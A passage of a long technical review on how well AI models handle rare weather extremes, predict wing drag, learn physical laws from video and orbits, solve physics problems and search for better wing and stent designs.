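A model can be accurate on average over a year and still forecast rare events badly. The original *FourCastNet* paper (2022) reports that the network missed part of the sharp drop in pressure at the centre of Hurricane Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to Category 5, the strongest class, in about 72 hours.

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, tested whether a learned weather model can forecast storms stronger than those it was trained on. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The team trained one version of FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, another without Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and others without the strong storms of a single ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. They then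 tested every version on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All the versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without any strong storms could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. The usual accuracy scores would not have exposed this failure. The versions missing strong storms from only one basin kept some skill there, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

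Two papers from October 2026 are more favourable. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that AI ensembles beat leading physics-based systems for most variables and lead times it examined, even for weather beyond the local historical record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the same for record-breaking heat over land, and weather station measurements confirmed it.

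Earlier studies had found that AI did worse on records, and part of the disagreement comes from scoring. If there is a 10% chance of a record 45°C and a 90% chance of 38°C, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast 38.7°C rather than the record, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that physics-based models usually do better if researchers score only the cases in which an extreme happened, while AI usually does better if the score penalises false alarms more heavily. An ensemble avoids this problem because about one member in ten can forecast the record.

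This does not account for Sun's result, since all the versions of FourCastNet had the same scoring problem and only the ones trained without strong storms failed. A more likely explanation is that a local record is often familiar weather in an unfamiliar place. A temperature that Paris has never had may be common in Seville, so a network trained on the whole globe has examples of it. Sun's team removed a whole class of storm from the training data, everywhere on the planet. For a wing, the equivalent of a local record would be a new combination of ordinary thickness, sweep and twist. For a network trained only on conventional wings, a blended wing body would be more like the Category 5 storm. The scoring problem hardly arises in steady cruise, where the solver gives one answer for each wing.

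There is some evidence that learned models can extrapolate. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model trained on rainstorms with the most severe ones withheld. It still generated many storms more severe than any in its training data, and they resembled the withheld storms. However, the model generates plausible storms and does not predict what a particular storm will do. An engineer designing a particular wing needs something closer to that kind of prediction.

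Chalumeau's team found that AI models located a cyclone's strong winds better than the IFS but tended to underestimate their peak speed. ERA5 also underestimates peak speed, and the weakness persisted in networks trained further on ECMWF's operational data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a remedy, which is to train on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual atmospheric data. WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained this way, forecast intensity better than specialised regional models, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used it since 2025. Its results support the case for adding wind-tunnel and flight measurements to the training data for wings.

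### What a drag count is worth

Aerodynamicists measure drag errors in counts, where one count is a difference of 0.0001 in the drag coefficient, C_D. This coefficient is the drag divided by the wing area and by the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air, ½ρV², where ρ is the air's density and V its speed.

The airliner in the earlier range calculation had an L/D of 18. At a typical cruise lift coefficient of 0.5, its drag coefficient is 0.5/18 = 0.0278, or 278 counts. One count is 0.36% of the drag and adds about 0.43 tonnes of fuel per flight, or 150 tonnes a year. A 1% improvement in L/D is less than three counts, so an error that varies by three counts from wing to wing can hide it.

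### Accuracy on wings

The 4,239 wings used in WingBench come from *SuperWing*, an open set of wing simulations by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025). They ran a solver on each wing at up to eight combinations of speed and angle, with speeds from Mach 0.75 to 0.90, and kept 28,856 solutions that settled to a steady answer. The solver averages over turbulent eddies, as industry solvers usually do. Earlier datasets mostly varied one existing wing, but Yang's team built each wing from scratch within ranges based on real ones, such as those of the Airbus A320 and Boeing 787.

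The networks were trained on 90% of the wings and tested on the other 10%. The best had an average error of about 2.5 counts in drag and 0.0028 in lift coefficient, which is roughly half a per cent of the lift in cruise. An older type of convolutional network was off by about 15 counts in drag.

Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, trained a larger network, AeroTransformer, on the same data and cut the drag error to about one count. AeroTransformer predicts pressure and friction at about 33,000 points on the wing's surface, and a program adds them up to get the drag. A version that predicted lift and drag directly did very well on its training wings but had about five times as much drag error on new ones. Matching the whole surface apparently makes it harder for a network to memorise its examples.

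The researchers then tested wings unlike those in the training set. They varied NASA's Common Research Model (CRM), a public design that resembles a modern airliner, to make 288 wings described by 153 numbers each. These wings had seven cross-sections that could change independently, while SuperWing uses one basic cross-section per wing. A network trained from scratch on about 450 CRM solutions did badly. AeroTransformer's surface error was 64% smaller before it had trained on any of those solutions, and training on them reduced the error further.

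| Test | Training data | Average drag error | Share of 278 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SuperWing network, new SuperWing wings | about 26,000 solutions | 2.5 counts | 0.9% |
| AeroTransformer, new SuperWing wings | about 26,000 solutions | 1.0 | 0.4% |
| AeroTransformer, CRM wings | SuperWing and tens of CRM solutions | 4.5 | 1.6% |
| AeroTransformer, CRM wings | SuperWing and 450 CRM solutions | 3.4 | 1.2% |
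| AeroTransformer, CRM wings | SuperWing and a thousand or more CRM solutions | 1.7 | 0.6% |

These are good results for the analysis claim. An error of one count is probably small enough for sorting candidate wings, and it is close to what a designer would need for fine choices. The shares in the last column may also overstate the error in cruise, because the tests include steep angles at which drag is much higher. But the error is larger on the CRM wings, which are only mildly unfamiliar. They have the same general layout as SuperWing's, and their sweep and proportions fall within its ranges. The average error also doesn't show whether the errors on two similar wings cancel when a designer compares them. Yang and Gholami's team warns that even modest errors can mislead a program that searches for a better shape.

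All these tests use the solver as the reference, so the error against real air is unknown. SuperWing's wings also have no fuselage, engines or tail. On the CRM wing and the DLR-F6, a German research design, the first team's network placed the shock waves well but made larger errors in their strength. The errors were largest on the inner part of the wing, where a real aircraft's fuselage would complicate the flow further.

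The SHIFT-Wing dataset from Luminary Cloud includes a fuselage. It has 1,698 shapes, each simulated at several speeds and angles, according to *SMART* (2026). All are variants of the CRM with no engines or tail, as *GeoTransolver* (2025) explains, and the solver automatically makes its grid finer around shock waves. This makes the dataset good for refining a conventional airliner, but good results on it are weak evidence that a network would work for other types of aircraft. *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) starts from 2,262 of its solutions and adds wind-tunnel measurements, the aircraft equivalent of the cyclone database.

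Engineers in industry rarely have thousands of solver solutions for their own design. In *GeoPT*, a project from MIT and Tsinghua University, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train a network with about 100. They took more than 10,000 cars, aeroplanes and ships from a public library of 3D shapes and scattered points around each one. They gave each point a random velocity and moved it in a straight line until it hit the surface, and the network learned to predict where the nearest part of the surface would be at each step. This needs no solver, and it teaches the network how a shape obstructs things moving past it. Pretraining on static shapes without the motion made the network worse in a test on cars, with an error of about 20%, against 9% with no pretraining.

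GeoPT then trained on solver data for each task. With 105 solutions for the CRM, its error in surface pressure was 8.8%, against 10.0% for the same network without the preparation. On a second aircraft dataset, which includes flight at Mach 7, the preparation reduced the error from 11.0% to 9.0%. The largest version of GeoPT had errors of 8.5% on the CRM and 8.4% on the second dataset. Across five tasks, GeoPT matched the unprepared network's accuracy with 20% to 60% fewer solver runs. The reduction was greatest for ships, whose shapes varied most, and smaller for the CRM, where little changed except the aileron angles.

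These percentages measure the total error relative to the whole field, so they aren't comparable with AeroTransformer's counts. A 9% error in pressure need not mean a 9% error in drag, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But a designer probably couldn't use a network this inaccurate to look for a 1% gain, though it might help with early choices between very different shapes.

### Speed-ups and the cost of the training data

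A claim that a network is thousands of times faster than a solver depends on which solver it was compared with. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that used machine learning to solve PDEs for fluids and claimed to beat a standard method. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning a comparison that made the standard method look worse than it is. McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs that researchers leave out negative results.

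A common way to get a misleading speed-up is to compare a rough network with a very accurate solver. Suppose a network has an error of 3.2%, and the solver's error is 0.05%. In many solvers, doubling the width of the cells quadruples the error and cuts the computation sixteenfold. Doubling it three times raises the solver's error to 3.2% and makes it about 4,000 times cheaper. A network that is 4,000 times faster than the accurate solver is therefore no faster than the coarse one. (The rule fails if the cells become too wide to capture a shock wave or the main eddies, so a solver can't always take this shortcut.)

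The same objection applies to the first FourCastNet, whose 80,000-fold speed-up came with larger errors than the IFS. FourCastNet 3 has a reported speed-up of only about 60-fold, but it is more convincing because the model is more accurate than the system it replaces. Kochkov's team also measured the speed-up of their repaired solver at equal accuracy.

A fair cost comparison should include training. Bonev's team used about 90,000 GPU-hours for the final training of FourCastNet 3, while one IFS forecast takes about 96 processor-hours. If a GPU-hour costs five times as much as a processor-hour, the training costs as much as about 4,700 IFS forecasts, or 94 ensembles of 50. A centre that runs two ensembles a day would recover the training cost in under seven weeks. This estimate leaves out failed experiments and the work of making ERA5, but ERA5 already existed and anyone can reuse it.

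For wings, the margin between computing time saved and computing time spent is much narrower. AeroTransformer predicts one wing at nine flight conditions in about 30 milliseconds. The solver takes about four minutes per condition on 160 processors, or 36 minutes in total, so the network appears about 70,000 times faster. But generating the SuperWing data took over four months on a 160-core cluster. The 450 extra CRM solutions took another 30 hours, which Yang and Gholami's team say is about the computing time needed for one complete optimisation with the adjoint method.

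For a designer optimising one wing once, the extra data alone would use up the entire saving, and the solver's answer would be more accurate. The network is worthwhile if the designer uses it for many searches around the same design, for example with different payloads or speeds, or can accept the 4.5-count error that comes with only tens of new solutions. The initial four months equal nearly a hundred adjoint optimisations, so training the network makes most sense if many teams share it, which is why Yang's team has released it publicly.

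Generating data from finer simulations can take a prohibitive amount of computing. Wu's team put the figure for one sample in a leading car dataset at 61,000 CPU-hours, so 100 samples would keep a single processor busy for about 700 years. GeoPT's 20% to 60% saving in data is therefore valuable, though the network still needs the rest.

*Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (November 2026) instead uses a network's prediction as the starting point for a solver, which then corrects it. Its test cases are closer to whole aircraft than SuperWing is, since they include the CRM with its fuselage and the DLR-F6 with fuselage and engine housings. The solver determines the final accuracy, so a poor prediction should mostly just lengthen the run. The speed-up is smaller than with a network alone, because the solver still has to run.

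### One model for many kinds of physics

Several groups want a physics model that covers many kinds of problems, as a language model covers many subjects. Walrus, from the research collaboration Polymathic AI, is one such effort. A general model might carry over what it learns from simulations that need little computing to those that need much more. AeroTransformer shows this kind of transfer between families of wings, although Yang and Gholami's team explicitly does not claim a universal model. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026) pursues the idea across different flow datasets, including SuperWing.

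Wu's team argue that earlier general models, such as Poseidon and DPOT, cover one family of physics on regular grids and do not carry over to the irregular shapes of industrial problems. GeoPT used the same preparation for air around cars and aircraft, water around ships, and stress in a car crash, and the preparation improved the results in every case. The team also tested it on how light bounces around a room, which has nothing to do with fluids. There it reduced the average error by only about 7%, from 0.097 to 0.090.

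GeoPT is general in a limited sense. The team trained it further separately for each task, using that task's solver data, which produced several specialised networks from the same starting point. A single network that could simulate all five problems without new data would be a much stronger result.

It is also unclear how much variety helps. Wu's team got better results when they expanded the library from about 10,000 shapes to 300,000, adding furniture, phones and computer-generated objects. The gain was largest on the second aircraft dataset, whose smooth shapes were rare in the original library. In a separate comparison, though, preparing the network on aeroplanes alone worked slightly better for that dataset than mixing in cars and ships, which was not true of any other task. Training on that dataset was also unstable, which the team attribute to differences between the training and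 test aircraft.

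## Tests of physical understanding in video and language models

The networks that predict weather and wing pressures learned from numbers that already described the physics. The best-known AI models learned from text, images or video instead. Researchers disagree about whether these models can learn how the world works, or only how people describe it and how it looks. The difference matters most in new cases. For example, past planetary positions are a good guide to next year's positions, but Newton's law of gravity can also predict the path of a spacecraft that hasn't launched yet.

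### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Part of his argument, which Brodsky describes in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, is that a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text that a person would need half a million years to read. In slides from April 2026, hosted by French Tech Journal (2026), LeCun adds that AI can prove theorems, yet nobody has a household robot. These arguments concern skills that children and cats pick up by living in the world. They apply less to engineering, because engineers do much of their work with equations and software.

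His technical argument, which he explains to James Manyika of Google in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, is more relevant. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. Scientists avoid this problem by leaving detail out. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules.

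LeCun's proposed design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), works similarly. One network, the encoder, turns a video clip into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for a later moment instead of that moment's pixels. The main difficulty in training is preventing the encoder from producing the same list for every clip, because identical lists would make prediction trivial and useless.

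A world model in LeCun's sense also takes an action as input and predicts the state that follows. A planner can then search for the actions that lead to a desired state, much as inverse design searches for a shape. He says a pure language model can't do this, but acknowledges that some systems generate many answers and select the best, which he calls a primitive form of search. This weakens his argument, since current agents also run code and revise their answers after seeing the results.

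LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at AMI Labs, whose stated main goal is "to build intelligent systems that understand the real world". IBM's *Beyond language* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion, that its target customers include aerospace firms, and that LeCun expects commercial uses to take years. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that AMI Labs had no product or research results of its own when it raised the money. Its reported investors include the Dassault group, whose companies include an aircraft maker.

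Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Brodsky that AI has used world models since the 1950s, and compared LeCun's proposal to suggesting that mathematics could be useful for physics. This is a fair point about credit, but it doesn't show that language models can do without a world model. Russell also doubts that deep learning will find physical laws by watching. He says humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, and that he has seen nothing resembling that process in current systems.

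Russell's example can also be used against LeCun. Maxwell's equations are already written down, so a model trained on text doesn't have to discover them, and it doesn't have to solve them if it can run a solver. IBM builds its industrial systems on roughly this principle. Anuradha Bhamidipaty, an engineer there, says that IBM uses language models to read the manuals and explain the results, and separate predictive models to do the forecasting. She gives safety as the reason, since an invented machine state could trigger a real intervention, while an invented reference in a summary is an inconvenience.

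LeCun asks whether a fluid dynamics simulator ever "understood" physics better than the people who wrote it. The simulator was useful either way because it applied the right equations to whatever shape it was given. An engineer can therefore test whether a model gives correct answers on new cases without deciding whether it understands physics.

### Laws of motion in generated video

Kang, Yue and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024). They wrote a simulator of coloured shapes moving on a flat screen, so they knew the exact law behind every video. In the simplest task, one ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The researchers trained video generators from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips per task. They then showed each model three frames of a new clip, enough to work out the speed, and measured how fast the ball moved in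 the frames it generated.

The models only had to learn that a ball keeps moving at the speed it already has. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the best model's average velocity error was 0.012, which was nearly perfect because the measuring method alone contributed 0.010. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358 as the number of clips grew a hundredfold.

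Kang's team found that the models were copying the most similar training clip. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction mid-screen. After training on red balls and blue squares, it could turn a red square into a ball, because it matched colour before shape.

The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. The team made scenes from four objects out of eight types, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the generated test videos physically abnormal when the training set had 6 combinations, and 10% when it had 60. The number of clips also rose tenfold, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Still, the result fits the pattern in weather forecasting, where networks coped with local records but failed on a class of storm missing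 from their training data. It is also mildly encouraging for wings that combine ordinary features in a new way, though generating a video that looks normal is a much lower standard than predicting drag accurately.

These models were small, with at most 456 million parameters, and were trained only on the simulated clips. Newer video models are trained on enormous amounts of real footage. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 40 everyday phenomena, with four videos per task from each model. The eight included ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 but no Google models.

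A generated video has no scale, so the researchers looked for relationships in which the unknown quantities cancel. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v under gravity g rises v²/(4g) and lands v²/g away, so its maximum height is a quarter of the distance, whatever v and g are. A program tracks the ball, measures both lengths in pixels and scores the video by how close their ratio is to a quarter. Up to 15 of the 100 points are for consistency, such as objects not vanishing. A video with poor consistency gets no credit for its physics.

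Seedance had the highest average, 57.76, and the lowest model averaged 18.81. The results differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | Correct behaviour | Scores across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels of water | Levels end up equal | 93 to 99 |
| Light hitting a mirror | Angle out equals angle in | 0 to 96 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 18 to 35 |
| Collision of two equal masses | Momentum is conserved | 5 to 26 |
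| Melting ice with a stone inside | Water level falls | 0 to 15 |

The models did best where the answer is a familiar final picture, such as two equal water levels. Free fall is among the most common events in film, and every model produced a steady, watchable ball, but the balls fell with the wrong timing. The average score was 26.61, of which 12 to 15 points were for consistency, so the physics alone scored only about 14 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

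The measurements are probably sound, because animations that obeyed physical laws exactly scored 97.5 on average. Small differences between models' scores are less informative, because the scoring program and a human judge ranked pairs of videos the same way 52% of the time, and two humans agreed only 57% of the time.

A high score could also come from the text prompt. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall because of the scene's physics or because the prompt told it to. Kang's team avoided this problem by giving the models only frames. Gao's team gave every model a prompt describing how the experiment should proceed, so success on the water levels may partly reflect the prompt. Free fall is a stronger test, since a prompt that asks for a falling ball doesn't supply its position in each frame.

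*PVBench* (2026) also uses measurements instead of judgement by eye. It estimates the 3D position and orientation of objects and computes how far a video departs from conservation laws. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but, unlike a CFD solver, do not enforce physical laws.

### Prediction without pixels

LeCun could accept all of these failures, since he argues that predicting pixels is the wrong approach. Some evidence from robots supports his own approach. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a Meta project he helped to lead, trained a JEPA network on a vast amount of internet video and then on 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings. The network learned to predict how an arm's movements would change the scene. A robot using the network could then pick up and move objects in places it had never been, by searching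 for the movements whose predicted result came closest to a target image.

This is real transfer to new cases, achieved with very little robot data, but the task tolerates errors. A robot can look again and correct its course after each movement, so it needs only a roughly correct prediction for the next moment. The researchers also supplied intermediate targets for the harder tasks. The result doesn't show whether the network would pass Kang's test with speeds it had never seen.

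### Did a network trained on orbits learn Newton's law?

A model can predict very accurately without having learned the law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of planet positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the next position in a sequence, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

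The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. In Newton's law the force is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had worked out this law from the orbits should need only a few examples of forces to get the rest right. Its forces were poor. Vafa's team used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's forces in five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

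The test is a little unfair. The path of a light planet hardly depends on its own mass, so the orbits contained little information about m₁. This could explain why the predicted forces had the wrong magnitudes, but not why they didn't vary with distance. The team found something similar with the board game Othello. A network that nearly always predicted legal moves often got the board wrong, but its wrong boards still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Networks seem to learn only as much as their training task requires, and predicting the next position on an orbit doesn't require knowing the force.

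Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found out why. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had shown that planets move in ellipses. Anyone with a long record of positions can fit an ellipse and continue it, with no idea of what causes the motion. Newton's method needs only the last two positions. With a short time step Δt and acceleration a, the next position is

r_next ≈ 2 r_now − r_previous + a Δt²

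Liu's team trained networks on position histories of different lengths, then tested how accurately a weighted sum of each network's internal numbers could reproduce the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. With a history of two positions, the weighted sum reproduced the force almost exactly (R² about 0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions less accurately (about 0.9). With a history of 100 positions, it reproduced the ellipse's dimensions more accurately than the force.

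The network with the ellipse made better predictions because fitting a curve to many points averages out small errors. Someone choosing by accuracy on ordinary orbits would have picked this network, the one without the force law. Liu's team speculates that the force-based network would do better on truly new cases. All their orbits had a sun of the same mass. If the mass varied, as it does between real solar systems, two positions would not be enough to work out the acceleration. Finding the force among a network's internal numbers also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

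The experiment shows that a designer can steer a network towards learning a physical law by limiting its input. Kochkov's team did something comparable for turbulence. Their network took only a small neighbourhood of the flow as input and therefore worked in new flows.

### Language models on physics problems

Language models are now very good at physics problems that have a definite answer. Published scores long suggested otherwise, so for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked Yale physicists and their students to review models' apparent mistakes on six benchmarks. On the three benchmarks made from existing exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 apparent mistakes they examined were faults in the question, the official answer or the grading. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as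 √6P/18, which is equal.

After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, up from a published 32.3%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, its score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists dropped 86 of the 202 physics questions in that exam, and the percentages correspond to about 95 right answers before and 91 after. The whole gain there therefore comes from removing questions, which is justified if they were all defective. The audit covered only questions that the model had failed every time, so defective questions that it happened to get right stayed in. This biases the corrected score upwards, though probably not enough to overturn the conclusion.

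A model that solves new problems in condensed matter theory has learned more than phrases, which counts against the claim that text can't teach physics. But each of these problems comes with its assumptions stated, and someone had already chosen it as the right problem to solve.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to transfer in *PHYRD*. In 43 of their problems, they changed the conditions of a published theory and asked for the consequences, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering the paper. Without access to outside material, the five models solved between 18.6% and 74.4% of these problems. Tools helped four of the five complete more problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. These results partly support the view that a model with a solver doesn't need to know physics itself, since the solver removes calculation errors, but the model still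 has to choose what to calculate.

Whole research projects are harder still. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. An AI agent gets a short brief, like one a professor might give at the start of a project, with no method specified. It has to produce numerical results, which a program checks, and a paper, which another AI model grades against the physicist's criteria. No model, in any set-up, passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%). Physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition were bigger weaknesses than gaps in knowledge or mistakes in execution.

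Computational engineering also needs that kind of intuition. Near stall, when air begins to separate from a wing, a solver that averages over the eddies can converge on a steady answer without reporting an error, even though the real flow is unsteady. A human specialist would distrust that answer, and an AI agent has to do the same, which takes more than reciting the equations.

### Forces and stresses

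The video tests are the least relevant of these results to aircraft. In the ratio test for a thrown ball, gravity cancels out, so a video in which the ball falls as slowly as on the Moon would pass. An engineer needs the force itself, in newtons. Video benchmarks also allow large errors. In Gao's test of how a pendulum's swing depends on its length, a 20% error in the tested ratio halves the score, and a 5% error still earns 80 out of 100. An airliner that weighs 300 tonnes and has a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 needs thrust equal to the weight of about 16.7 tonnes. A 1% saving is 167 kg, a difference that would not be visible in a video of the aircraft.

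Stress is just as invisible, and errors in predicting it often matter more. Repeated loading slowly cracks metal, and a part's life falls steeply as the stress rises. If life falls with the fifth power of the stress, a model that predicts a stress 5% too low will overstate the part's life by about 29%.

*World Embedding Benchmark* (2026) is a little closer to engineering. It pairs videos of physics simulations with the underlying quantities and tests whether a model's internal representation of a video contains those quantities. Even a model that did this well would be limited to what a camera can record, which mostly excludes the pressure on a wing in flight and the thin layer of air that causes friction on it.

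LeCun's argument about leaving out detail is also weaker for aerodynamics than for robotics. Nobody has written down equations for a cluttered kitchen, so a robot has to learn which details to ignore. Physicists made that choice for air long ago, when they replaced the molecules with pressure, temperature and velocity. LeCun describes networks that learn from simulations to predict lift, drag and turbulence at a coarse scale, and these are the kind of learned simulator Anandkumar favours.

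The orbit experiments are more relevant to those simulators. A network that predicts drag to within one count on familiar wings may have learned a pattern that fits its training range without learning the underlying physics, much as a model can fit an ellipse to an orbit without learning the force that produces it. The network's average error on similar wings can't show whether this has happened. An engineer can check by running a solver on wings chosen to differ from the training data, such as wings with more sweep than any in that data, and measuring how quickly the network's error grows.

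## Experiments in which AI searches for a better design

Even with a simulator that predicts drag accurately, an engineer or a program has to decide which shapes to try and which one to keep. In 2025 and 2026, several teams gave that job to AI systems and scored the resulting designs by simulation.

### A search with 32 solver runs

In WingBench, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, a program searches for the transonic wing with the highest lift-to-drag ratio (L/D). Of the 38 numbers that describe each wing, 20 set its cross-section and 18 set its outline and how the wing changes from root to tip. The task has three versions, with required lift coefficients of 0.15 (low load), 0.41 (nominal) and 0.66 (high load). At each of three speeds between Mach 0.785 and 0.853, the flow solver tilts the wing until it produces the required lift. The score is the geometric mean of the three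 L/D values (the cube root of their product).

Each search can use up to 4,096 predictions from AeroTransformer, the network that came within about one drag count on familiar wings, and 32 CFD evaluations, run one after another. A prediction takes about a second, while a CFD evaluation takes about 30 processor-core hours. All 32 evaluations take about 970 core-hours, or two and a half days on a 16-core machine.

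Of the 6,629 CFD evaluations that the team recorded, 4,009 (60%) returned no score. In 2,730 of these, the meshing program, which builds the grid of cells around the wing, rejected the shape or stopped without producing a usable grid. Nearly all the other failures were solver runs that crashed or ran out of time.

A wing that fails might still be able to fly. When the team rebuilt the grids for 1,913 shapes that had failed at the meshing stage, using 129 layers of cells instead of the standard 81, 605 of them got a valid grid. An AI searching in WingBench therefore learns about the weaknesses of one meshing program as well as about wings. An engineer could repair a bad grid by hand, but an automatic search has to avoid the shapes that cause one.

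AeroTransformer gives no warning of these failures. It was trained only on converged solutions, and it returns a number for any shape. The team also trained programs on the SuperWing records to predict failures. At low load, these programs' predictions for the wings that the optimisers proposed were about as good as guessing.

### What solver feedback adds

Yang's team compared five conventional optimisers. Three use CMA-ES, a standard method that draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them, and shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. The simplest version does its whole search on AeroTransformer, then sends its 32 best wings to the CFD solver in order. Another version uses each CFD result to decide which of its saved wings to test next, but cannot create new ones. The feedback-guided version resumes its search after each CFD result and changes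 the kind of wing it proposes.

The fourth optimiser uses the same feedback with differential evolution, which makes a new candidate by adding part of the difference between two existing wings to a third. The fifth, SMAC3, fits a statistical model to the CFD results and does not use AeroTransformer.

The team also tested an AI agent running on a cheap language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent could study the SuperWing data, write and run code, fit its own models and call AeroTransformer. It had no instructions on how to organise the work. The table shows how many runs out of ten found a wing with a valid score, and the average L/D of those wings.

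| Method | Low load | Nominal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| CMA-ES, feedback reorders saved wings | 0 | 4 (33.22) | 5 (32.12) |
| CMA-ES, feedback changes new wings | 6 (16.76) | 10 (33.04) | 10 (31.64) |
| Differential evolution with feedback | 10 (17.52) | 10 (31.09) | 10 (27.05) |
| SMAC3 | 9 (10.56) | 7 (17.00) | 6 (12.82) |
| AI agent | 10 (18.23) | 10 (33.04) | 10 (30.24) |

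These values are far above an airliner's 18, largely because they are for a wing alone. The agent's row gives the best wing found in each run. In two of its 30 runs, the last wing the agent recommended had failed.

At nominal load, the agent and the feedback-guided version of CMA-ES tied at 33.04. The two versions that kept to their saved wings averaged 33.22, about 0.5% better, in the runs that produced a wing, but only four in ten of their runs did.

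The saved wings all came from one search on one learned simulator, so they tended to have the same faults. If the meshing program failed on one, it would probably fail on the next, and testing them in a different order did not help. The feedback-guided version could move to a different kind of wing. At nominal load, 77% of its CFD runs produced a valid score, compared with 26% without feedback.

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 103 tasks in eight categories of shape, including aerofoils, delta wings, cars and a combat drone. The optimisers search using learned simulators, and a solver, if one is available, checks only the final design. In one search to reduce a car's drag, the predicted drag coefficient reached 0.065, while production cars are rarely below 0.2. The search had pushed 16 of the car's 20 shape settings to or near their limits, and the rear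 of the car drooped towards the road.

The same thing happened with a blended wing body. The optimisers converged on an aircraft about as wide as it was long, with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, compared with 0.027 for a reference design. When the researchers required a wider wingspan, the searches produced a different extreme shape, also with implausibly low predicted drag.

A language model could in principle ignore feedback and rely on what it learned in training. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, tested for this using a stent, a small metal scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. A balloon expands the stent inside the vessel, straining the metal most at the bends of the zigzag struts. The team asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to reduce the strain in the 60 bends. After each simulation, the agent received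 the strain in every bend.

The researchers then replayed part of the run with the strains shuffled between bends, so that plausible numbers were attached to the wrong bends. They asked the agent to predict which bends would be most strained in its next designs. Of its 18 answers, 14 were among the five most strained bends in the shuffled data, and only one was among the five that were really most strained. With the true data, 12 of 18 were among the real top five. Later in the run, only the agent with true data aimed its changes at the most strained bends. The test had only two repeats of each kind, and the agent's largest change in the shuffled version did not follow the false numbers. The test is still fairly good evidence that the agent was using the results.

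Older language models used feedback less well. *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) introduced RocketBench, in which a model designs an amateur rocket, a simulator flies it, and the model gets the result and tries again. One task was to reach an altitude of 3,048 metres with a cheap rocket that lands gently. Claude 3.7 scored 63 out of 100 with its first design and levelled off at 75.73 after 30 attempts. A person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions started at 44 and reached 76.57 on the fifth attempt. On a harder task, landing at a chosen point 5.65 km away, the person reached 91.60 and the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached 71.78.

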